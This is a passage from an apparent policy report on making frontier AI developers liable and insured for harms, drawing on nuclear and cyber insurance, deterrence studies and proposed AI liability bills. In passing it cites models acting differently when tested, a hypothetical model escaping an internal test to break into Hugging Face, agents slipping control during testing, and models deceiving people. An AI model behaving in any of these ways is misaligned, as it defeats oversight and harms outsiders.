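That comes to a little over $16 billion. If an accident costs more, Congress has to consider whether to provide further relief. The Code of Federal Regulations limits what owners pay toward their share to about $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

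The shared layer gives every owner a financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. Weil suggests a similar arrangement for frontier developers, in which each would pay part of the cost of any catastrophe one of them caused.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can judge an unfamiliar risk comes from nuclear premiums. A 1981 study inferred from them that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time put the figure at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. Some of their accuracy may have been luck, since insurers tend to charge extra for any risk they don't understand. But this caution is useful when the customer is overconfident.

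It is less clear how much insurers knew about individual plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the primary cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout notes that the pool's ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own reports, which suggests the ratings are sensible but could also mean the insurers learn a good deal from the regulator. An AI insurer in the United States would have no comparable regulator to learn from.

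### Who pays above the cap

Weil objects to using the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because its cap on liability leaves the largest losses with the public. In Weil's view, a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defended a liability cap, arguing that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. Lawmakers could improve on that limit by setting the cap well above what developers own and making them insure up to it. He feared that nobody could afford the premiums without a cap. He also doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thought it would just lead them to do less.

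Both points have weakened since 2024. Anthropic now has roughly $250 billion, so a $200 billion cap would reduce how much it could lose. And if nobody knows how to make a system safe, doing less may be the most important precaution.

But removing the cap would not make insurers charge for the largest risks. If a $1 trillion catastrophe had a 0.2 per cent chance of happening, an insurer whose coverage stopped at $20 billion would expect to pay only $40 million, or 2 per cent of the expected harm. Weil accepts that premiums will largely fail to reflect such risks. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight. He also argues that the precautions an insurer would demand against smaller accidents, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, mostly protect against catastrophes too. His plan for near-miss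 damages relies on a similar overlap in precautions.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from more than two decades of cyber insurance. Insurers had little data, because companies did not have to report most attacks, and the data they did have went out of date as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers. The insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

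Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, they relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Inspecting customers more closely risked driving them to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security rarely made a policy cheaper. Insurers often lacked good evidence about which security measures worked best, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place.

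Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring a few basic protections, such as a second form of identification at login. Their overall pricing has also held up fairly well. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, claims on American cyber policies came to only 32 per cent of premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough, helped by policies that excluded many catastrophes, but not that they made anyone safer. Trout acknowledges that it is also weak evidence of how well they priced individual customers.

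Of cyber insurance's failures, the reliance on questionnaires is the least likely to recur with frontier AI. A cyber insurer with thousands of customers cannot station an engineer at each of them, but an insurer that stood to lose $2 billion on each of five developers could easily afford to. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that such access is possible. If the law made insurance compulsory and there were only one insurer, a developer could not avoid a thorough inspection by switching insurers.

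Poor data would be a bigger problem for insurers of AI than it was for insurers of cyberattacks, because there have been few serious AI accidents and no catastrophes to learn from. Trout points out that testers can attack an AI model cheaply and repeatedly, which nobody can do with a working nuclear plant, though a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

An insurer would also have to decide which safeguards to require. These requirements would be prescriptive rules, so the insurer would face the difficulty that Weil thinks disqualifies regulators. It has some advantages over an agency, because it loses money when its rules fail and can change them when it renews a policy. But neither advantage helps much if nobody has yet found a safeguard that works.

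Trout argues that even crude premiums would help. Premiums that rose with the size of a developer's operations would make rapid expansion more expensive and might slow the race between developers. That is plausible, but such premiums would not reward developers for taking care, and neither would the tax on model size that Weil rejected.

The lawyers would probably behave as they did in cyber insurance, at least under negligence, where a record of missing safeguards can lose a defendant the case. Trout proposes disclosure laws and liability without fault as remedies, and he considers California's SB 53 a step in the right direction. Schwarcz and Wolff also support that law, so both sides agree that insurers will not gather enough information without help from legislators.

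### The market in 2026

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions this year. W.R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest, which would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an allegation alone.

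An insurer may not use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Many older policies still cover AI by default because they don't mention it. The exclusions also mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, and have little direct bearing on the companies that train frontier models.

CSIS reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, showing whether eight kinds of corporate insurance policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Cover is available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. These figures make the gap in coverage look larger than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Businesses can still insure against harms including bodily injury and property damage from defective AI.

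Some specialist insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance, which is a small example of the process Weil has in mind. But these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Frontier developers hold little insurance compared with the harm they could cause. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged OpenAI's policy, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers. Insurers normally count on their customers not all having accidents at the same time. Kalinich worries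 about a single mistake that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once, since so many businesses rely on the same few models.

Insurers do not claim to understand the risk well. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

### Making the developers insure each other

A law requiring $2 billion of cover would therefore be hard to comply with from the start. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. Those premiums would fund one full payout every 10 to 17 years, before the insurer's other costs. The average single-reactor nuclear site pays about 0.2 per cent. Trout thinks insurers would probably refuse to sell AI cover much above $500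 million.

Trout would prefer AI developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with the government threatening to force commercial insurers into a joint pool if the developers fail to do so. Nuclear operators have a mutual that covers damage to their own plants, and its members must also belong to an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety advice. Trout reports that this body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about warnings he had not acted on.

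A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, so most of its knowledge would come from the developers themselves. It might still stop G, because developers C, D and E judged the risk of a release much better than G did. Under ordinary liability they had no reason to intervene, but if they had to help pay for G's accidents, they would want G to pay a high premium or wait. They might also exaggerate the danger to hold back a competitor, so the mutual would need enough independence to distinguish real concerns from exaggerated ones. It would not help against a danger that all the developers had underestimated.

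## Has liability made other dangerous industries safer?

The argument for liability depends on companies taking more care when they have to pay for harm. Economists have tested this prediction in industries where the law changed who pays after an accident, or where some victims could sue and others could not. Making employers pay for injuries at work seems to have saved many lives. Doctors order more tests when patients can sue them, but there is little sign that the patients end up healthier. Small aircraft crashed less often after Congress barred lawsuits against the makers of older planes.

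### Accidents at work and on the road

Under workers' compensation, an employer pays set benefits to anyone injured on the job, usually through an insurer and whether or not the employer was careless. The worker generally gives up the right to sue. This is close to strict liability, except that a schedule rather than a jury fixes the payment. American states adopted the system in the early twentieth century, mostly in place of negligence suits. According to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, the share of payrolls that went to accident victims then rose by 75 to 200 per cent.

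Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with federal data on workplace deaths. They estimated that the fatality rate would be over 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Better benefits could make workers less careful, but higher premiums seemed to make employers careful enough to offset that.

The estimate is a long extrapolation. Every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so Moore and Viscusi had to use differences in benefits to infer what would happen without it. States with generous benefits may also have had safer workplaces for other reasons.

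Even if the figure is right, conditions were unusually favourable. Workplace injuries are common, employers already knew about machine guards and safety harnesses, and injured workers did not have to prove carelessness. A statute could also spare victims of AI accidents from proving carelessness, but it could not supply known precautions. Employers also recovered much of what they paid, because workers accepted lower wages where benefits were better. An AI developer could expect no such discount from an outsider like Hugging Face, so the developer would bear more of the cost.

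Researchers have also tested whether roads become more dangerous when drivers face less liability. No-fault laws make each driver's own insurer pay for injuries, so a careless driver has less to fear from a lawsuit. Some studies of New Zealand and Quebec found that road deaths rose markedly after the change, while studies of American states found no effect. In *Big Data and Deterrence* (Jotwell, 2015), the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom counts nearly a dozen attempts to settle the question and calls the evidence mixed. But careless drivers may also die in their own crashes, so liability probably does less to make them careful than it would for a company whose accidents mostly hurt other people.

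### Patients who cannot sue

Active-duty American service members cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Family members treated there can sue, and so can service members sent to civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to study how doctors behave when a patient has no right to sue.

Frakes and Gruber measured the difference between care on and off base for active-duty patients, who could sue only off base, and compared it with the difference for patients who could sue in either place. They used this second group because military hospitals may differ from civilian ones in ways other than liability. They also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go to hospitals they could sue. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

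NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of a study by Frakes and Gruber, reports that patients who could not sue got about 5 per cent less inpatient care by either of the study's methods. They also had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital.

So the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to order more tests, with no measurable benefit. AI developers could likewise run more of the standard evaluations that a jury would recognise without making their models much safer. This finding may not apply to other doctors and patients, though. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people, so the tests may have had fewer bad outcomes to prevent.

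Most other research on malpractice looks at caps on damages for pain and suffering, which many states have introduced. If liability prevents mistakes, injuries to patients should rise after a state adopts a cap. Zabinski and Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* that some did. An early version of their study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. According to Engstrom, avoidable hospital injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the five states, but deaths did not. The increase was gradual, which could explain why studies of the first years after a cap had missed it. The published version claims only that certain non-fatal events became more common.

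Broader research on malpractice has mostly found no link between liability and the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Some examined caps on damages or other reforms, and others compared doctors' insurance premiums or how often patients had won payments. Of the 20 studies that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

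*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) covers more than 100 findings and concludes that caps on damages reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in that conclusion, paid for the review. The review also acknowledges that a study can find no effect because its estimates are imprecise. When events are infrequent, researchers may need to pool them to detect any deterrent effect (UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, 2022).

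Medicine is a weak test of whether paying for harm makes people careful, because doctors pay for little of the harm they cause. Engstrom reports that only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims gets nothing. That leaves about one payment for every 60 negligent injuries. An insurer usually makes the payment, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on how many patients have sued. Under Shavell's formula, a company with the same odds of paying would treat a $100 million accident as if it cost less than $2 million.

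A frontier developer that had to pay most claims from its own funds would have a much stronger reason to take care than doctors, who almost never pay. The comparison with doctors is closer for AI-assisted fraud, where victims rarely know whom to sue. Liability still changes doctors' behaviour, so they must be responding to something other than having to pay. Courtemanche and Garuccio mention stress, lost time and damage to reputation, all of which could influence a developer's executives too.

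Raising the required standard of care may work better than raising damages for mistakes. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved when the law began holding doctors to a higher clinical standard, but they found no decline in quality after damage caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the improvement came in places where care had been poor and included fewer injuries to mothers in childbirth.

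Courts held doctors to a standard that better doctors already met, much as Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not having radios. The same approach could bring a careless AI developer up to the level of its competitors, but only if someone has already worked out what good practice is.

### When pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer

Since 1994, a federal law has barred most product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane is 18 years old. Manufacturers had been facing lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. About 70 per cent of the fleet was already past that age when the law took effect, so most owners immediately lost the right to bring such claims.

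A manufacturer can't redesign a plane when it turns 18, so any sudden change in safety at that age should come from the people who own and fly it. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this to separate the behaviour of pilots from that of manufacturers. They followed 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003, a total of 367,176 years of aircraft records, and controlled for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture.

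A plane had about a 0.74 per cent chance of an accident in a given year, and Helland and Tabarrok found that this chance fell by about 11 per cent when the owner could no longer sue. They got almost the same result from planes that reached the age limit in later years, and found no effect when they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a fall of about 15 per cent, but that could have been chance. In the version they published in 2012, the reduction was about 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

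Pilots seem to have become more careful. They wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often, and they flew far less at night, when crashes are more likely to be fatal. Their response to a change in who would pay is a little surprising, since their own lives were already at risk. Perhaps some of them cared about what their families could recover in damages.

The result shows that compensation can make victims less careful when they have a lot of control over the danger. It does not show that manufacturers' liability is useless, since the planes had left the factory long before. Victims' carelessness matters for some AI harms, such as those to a business that lets an agent run its accounts unsupervised. It matters much less for harms to outsiders, who often don't know they are at risk.

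Liability can also affect safety by changing which products people use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90 per cent. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent over the next two decades. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability was probably not the only reason sales fell so far, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

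The ageing of the fleet has no close parallel in AI, because older models are usually less capable and so less able to cause a catastrophe. The homebuilt planes are a more worrying precedent, because if liability made the leading developers' models expensive, some users would switch to openly released or foreign models from developers that American courts could not force to pay.

### New products and new precautions

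*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that low to moderate liability costs encouraged innovation in manufacturing companies, while very high costs discouraged it. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15 per cent. That fits the prediction that companies look for ways to avoid paying damages, but the figure covers research of all kinds, and higher spending doesn't mean that the research succeeded.

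The position of frontier developers on this curve depends on the size of the awards. Damages for one crashed server would probably be at the low end, and the $2 billion award in Weil's clinical trial could well be at the high end. Weil might not object if awards that large led a developer to release fewer models, since he counts delay as a precaution.

Medical devices provide more recent evidence. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading device companies with the companies' new products. After lawsuits over one category of device, companies introduced fewer new products in that category, whether or not they had been sued themselves. They did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow.

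Lawsuits seem to have held back product launches more than research. An AI developer that reacted this way would keep training new models but release fewer of them. That would protect the public from dangers that come with release, but not from those posed by unreleased models, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

Galasso and Luo also report in their abstract that litigation "appears to induce firms to develop safer devices". Of these studies, theirs comes closest to showing that liability leads companies to invent safety measures. But a company can also make a device safer by copying a competitor's material or adding a well-known safeguard. None of these studies identifies a previously unknown precaution that a company found because it might have to pay damages.

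That gap exists partly because researchers can count deaths, patents and product launches much more easily than they can show that an idea was new and that a company would not have pursued it without liability. Liability may have produced such discoveries without leaving clear evidence. Still, Weil's argument relies on this effect more than on any other, and the evidence for it is indirect.

An earlier study of medical implants found that liability did more harm to innovation. Patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the material, after the implant maker went bankrupt. Suppliers of similar polymers then faced a sudden increase in liability risk. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation by implant makers fell sharply compared with innovation by makers of other devices, but found no significant change in patenting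 of the polymers.

Jaw implants were a small market for DuPont, so it could stop supplying implant makers instead of helping to make the implants safer. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals to let victims sue cloud providers and chip makers for harm caused by AI. But a chip maker earns far more from frontier AI developers than DuPont did from jaw implants, so it would be much less willing to lose them as customers.

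### Ways to avoid paying

Some companies respond to liability by organizing themselves so that victims can't collect damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied industries that expose workers to hazards that may make them ill many years later. A small company in such an industry has few assets to lose in court, and it may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American companies by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980.

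A frontier developer can't do quite the same, because training a leading model costs too much for a small company. It could still leave the riskiest uses to small companies that fine-tune or deploy its models. Whether this would protect the developer depends on whether the law also lets victims sue it.

A large company can also keep a dangerous business in a subsidiary. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed the law in only some parts of the country, so Akey and Appel (2021) could compare the subsidiaries it affected with others. They found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at plants whose parents had gained protection. The main reason was that the plants invested less in controlling pollution, and there was little sign that they produced more.

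This is probably the best evidence on how companies treat outsiders when they expect to pay less for harming them. Pollution harms people who are neither customers nor employees, as an AI-assisted attack can, and precautions against it were already available. A company such as Alphabet could also put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. But there are so few frontier developers that lawmakers could fairly easily notice this and make the parent liable by statute.

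Employers can also mislead insurers. Workers' compensation premiums depend partly on how dangerous a job is, so an employer saves money by listing a roofer as a clerk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, looked at federal investigations of accidents in which employees were doing work outside their official duties. When states raised required benefits and insurance became more expensive, employers paid workers more for taking deadly risks in such tasks. Makowsky and Bacon interpret this as a sign of widespread evasion. An AI developer whose premium depended on its models' dangerous capabilities would have a similar reason to understate them, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a roofer listed as a clerk.

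### Too few accidents to learn from

The industries in these studies differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how much the results can tell us.

| Setting | How common was the harm? | Did people know how to prevent it? | Who had to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Frequent | Mostly | A very large number of employers |
| Hospitals | Frequent | Often | Many thousands of doctors |
| Small aircraft | 1,778 accidents in 1993 | Mostly | Owners and pilots of over 200,000 planes |
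| Medical devices | Frequent enough for many lawsuits | Partly | Leading device companies |
| Industrial pollution | Continuous | Yes | Thousands of plants |
| AI catastrophes | None yet | Mostly not | A handful of developers |

Medical devices are the closest match to AI on the second question, since designing a better one can require research. Ball expects researchers to make piecemeal progress on controlling AI without ever solving the problem perfectly. If he is right, AI safety might improve as devices do, through many small changes, and liability could reward each of them. If safety depends on one discovery that nobody is close to making, even the device studies are a poor guide to how liability would affect AI.

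Most of the victims in these studies were customers, patients or employees, whereas AI could harm many people who have no dealings with the company responsible. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that product liability should be used selectively because markets already encourage companies to make safer products. Markets do much less to protect outsiders, so liability could matter more for them than most of these studies suggest.

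Researchers could not measure liability's effect on catastrophes even if it were large enough to matter. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 0.2 per cent annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and liability reduces that chance by 11 per cent, the same percentage by which the loss of liability reduced aircraft accidents. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years would be 82 per cent without liability and 84 per cent with it, so nobody could tell from 20 years without a catastrophe whether liability had worked.

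Researchers studying AI liability would also lack a good comparison group. Malpractice researchers can compare doctors in Texas with those in states that had no damages cap, but a frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California adopted strict liability, users in Texas would get the same safer model or the same delay, and a comparison of the two states would show no difference.

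Smaller accidents, such as the at least 80 times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, would be easier to study. If such incidents fell by half after a change in the law, the fall would probably not be due to chance, but a fall of 11 per cent, to about 71, easily could be. Even a large fall would be hard to interpret without independent access to the logs, because a developer that feared lawsuits might have started looking less closely for incidents.

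## How can liability and regulation be combined in law?

A developer that fears lawsuits may look less closely for incidents, but a regulator can require it to keep looking and report what it finds. Liability can give a developer a reason to do more than the regulator knew to require. In Shavell's model, using both is generally better than using either alone, because each partly makes up for the other's weakness. Lawmakers have proposed many ways to combine them for AI, and they disagree most about how far obeying a rule should protect a developer from being sued.

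### Why two imperfect tools can beat one

In Shavell's model, the regulator sets a minimum standard and liability applies on top of it. The standard binds companies that lawsuits would not deter. Because liability leads the most dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, so fairly harmless companies waste less money meeting it.

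Suppose developers A and B each create $20 million of expected harm and expect to pay for half of any harm they do. A precaution that everyone knows about would cost each of them $3 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm. A second precaution, which no official has heard of, would prevent another $10 million of expected harm at each company. It would cost A $3 million and B $12 million.

| Legal arrangement | Spending on precaution | Expected harm | Total cost |
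|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $0 | $40m | $40m |
| A rule requiring the known precaution | $6m | $30m | $36m |
| Liability alone | $3m | $30m | $33m |
| The rule and liability | $9m | $20m | $29m |

Under liability alone, neither developer takes the known precaution, because it would save each of them only $2.5 million in expected damages. A does take the second precaution, which saves it $5 million. Under the rule alone, both developers take only the known precaution. Under liability and the rule together, A takes both precautions and B takes only the known one.

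That advantage disappears if obeying the rule protects a developer from lawsuits. A would then have no reason to take the second precaution, and the total would return to $36 million, which is worse than under liability alone.

### When breaking a rule proves carelessness

American courts already link liability and regulation through the doctrine of negligence per se. *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) concerned a man who died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights that a New York statute required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence in itself, so the jury did not have to decide whether a careful driver would have used them.

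The statute must have been meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a storm washed a man's sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The English court refused his claim because Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to stop sheep from drowning.

A law requiring developers to monitor every test of a hacking model would have made Hugging Face's negligence case much easier. Most AI laws instead require documents and reports. If a developer never published the safety framework that California requires, the victim of an attack would struggle to show that the missing document caused the attack. The victim might do better if the developer had promised a particular kind of monitoring in its framework and then skipped it, provided the court accepted the broken promise as a breach of a safety statute. That possibility would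 give developers another reason to promise less in their frameworks.

Breaking a safety statute usually hurts a defendant more than obeying it helps, because courts generally treat the statute as a minimum. Compliance is evidence of care but does not settle the case. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply the same approach to AI products. A product that violated a safety statute would be "deemed defective" with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. A court could count compliance in the developer's favour but still find a defect. This fits Shavell's result well, because the rule sets a minimum and the developer is still liable if it ignores a danger the rule missed.

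### Lawsuits as information for regulators

Lawsuits can also show regulators what their rules have missed. The law professor Catherine Sharkey develops this idea from the Food and Drug Administration's experience with AI medical devices, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*. Some of these devices keep changing after they go on sale, so a review beforehand cannot cover everything they will do. Sharkey wants either manufacturers to report new information to the agency or lawsuits to expose the problems. Regulators could learn from the lawsuits before adopting a formal rule.

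Sharkey's proposal builds on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court barred most product liability claims over high-risk devices that had passed the agency's full safety review. Devices that reach the market through a quicker process, by showing that they closely resemble an existing product, get no such protection. Sharkey would have courts allow a claim if it raises a risk that the agency did not consider when it approved the product.

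If regulatory approval shielded AI developers from liability only for risks the agency had considered, they would remain liable for dangers that officials had not thought of. This rule is less helpful when officials know about a danger but not how to prevent it. If an agency had considered the risk that a model might deceive people and approved the model anyway, its developer would have little reason to look for a better way to prevent deception. Developers might also submit very long lists of risks so they could later claim the agency had considered them all.

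The proposal needs an agency that reviews models thoroughly, and the United States has none for frontier AI. Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's small centre is closer to the quicker review process for medical devices, so by Sharkey's reasoning it should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Private settlements would also keep some of the information from regulators.

Ramakrishnan is more worried that liability may discourage developers from collecting and sharing information about risks. He calls tort law "actively perverse" in some respects, because society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate developers and reduce the risks before any harm occurs. This would complement Sharkey's proposal well, since investigators could demand information that a developer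 was afraid to collect or share.

### Fault or strict liability

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on making sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). But Bessent wants to use existing law, which mostly means negligence, and negligence gives developers little reason to look for new precautions. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough even for known dangers (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). The main federal hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own.

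Legislators have proposed both fault-based and strict rules.

| Law or proposal | When the developer is liable | Who could sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | It failed to take reasonable care | The state attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | It was at fault, with easier proof for victims | Anyone with a claim under national law | Withdrawn in 2025 |
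| EU Product Liability Directive | Its product was defective | Injured individuals | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| Rhode Island's S0358 | Its model did something that would be a tort if a person did it | Injured non-users | In committee in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | It was careless, or its product was defective | Attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals | Introduced in 2025 |
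| CLAIM Act | Its agent caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Injured third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its plan was, whether it followed the plan and how the plan compared with those of other developers. Like ordinary negligence, this standard would have done little to reward a developer for taking more care than its competitors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it singled out models by their cost and size, and he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous.

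A newer fault-based bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. It also covers the operators of AI agents and adds criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A jury would still have to decide which limits were reasonable.

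Rhode Island's bill, which Weil helped design, comes close to strict liability because the victims in his phishing example would not have to name a precaution that the developer failed to take. They would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on the defendant's state of mind, so the bill lets a court presume that the AI system had the state of mind the court would infer from similar conduct by a person. The developer can try to rebut that presumption.

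Under this rule, liability depends on how the AI system behaved, not on how careful the developer was. If a model handled a stranger's computer as a careful technician would have, and the computer broke anyway, the developer would owe nothing. The developer would also owe nothing under the bill if a user deliberately used the model to commit a crime. The bill therefore gives developers a reason to look for ways to stop models from misbehaving on their own, but not to look for better safeguards against criminals.

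Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act has a similar aim at the federal level. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

A legislature could also reserve strict liability for the worst harms. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes even if they had followed industry practice. But a developer's limited assets weaken liability most in catastrophes, and according to the bill's findings, such harm could be too large for victims or other companies to absorb or insure. Strict liability for smaller accidents would probably do more to change developers'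 behaviour, because they could pay the damages.

### The European rule on unknown dangers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless or that a safer design was possible. Plaintiffs have a harder task in the many American courts that require them to show a reasonable alternative design.

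However, manufacturers keep a "development risk" defence. A developer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence weakens the incentive to investigate unknown dangers, and that incentive is the main attraction of strict liability for AI.

AI developers may find the defence hard to use. Models are already known to sometimes deceive people or ignore instructions, so a developer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the general problem. The defence would be more likely to succeed for a kind of failure that no researcher had ever seen. The directive lets EU countries remove the defence for some categories of product, and a country that wanted liability to encourage safety research would have a good reason to remove it for frontier AI.

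### Who has to prove what

A victim who cannot examine a model may lose a lawsuit for lack of evidence, whatever the liability rule. The European Commission tried to address this with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output, as long as the connection was reasonably likely. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

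The Product Liability Directive similarly helps claimants. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a jury could infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar "malfunction doctrine" in negligence cases. These changes would bring fault-based rules closer to strict liability, because the victim would no longer have to identify a precaution the defendant failed to take.

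### Who may sue, and whom

Letting only an attorney general sue, as SB 1047 would have done, prevents large numbers of weak claims, but it also makes deterrence depend on one office's budget and political priorities. In Shavell's terms, it lowers the chance that a company will face a lawsuit after doing harm.

Several of these texts would not cover Hugging Face well. The EU directive compensates only individuals. The heading of the AI LEAD Act's main section refers to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but the bill's list of who may sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill also judges a product's defects at the time of "sale or distribution", which fits badly with a model that escaped from an internal test. Rhode Island's approach would suit the break-in better, because a person who broke into a company's computers would clearly be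 committing a wrong.

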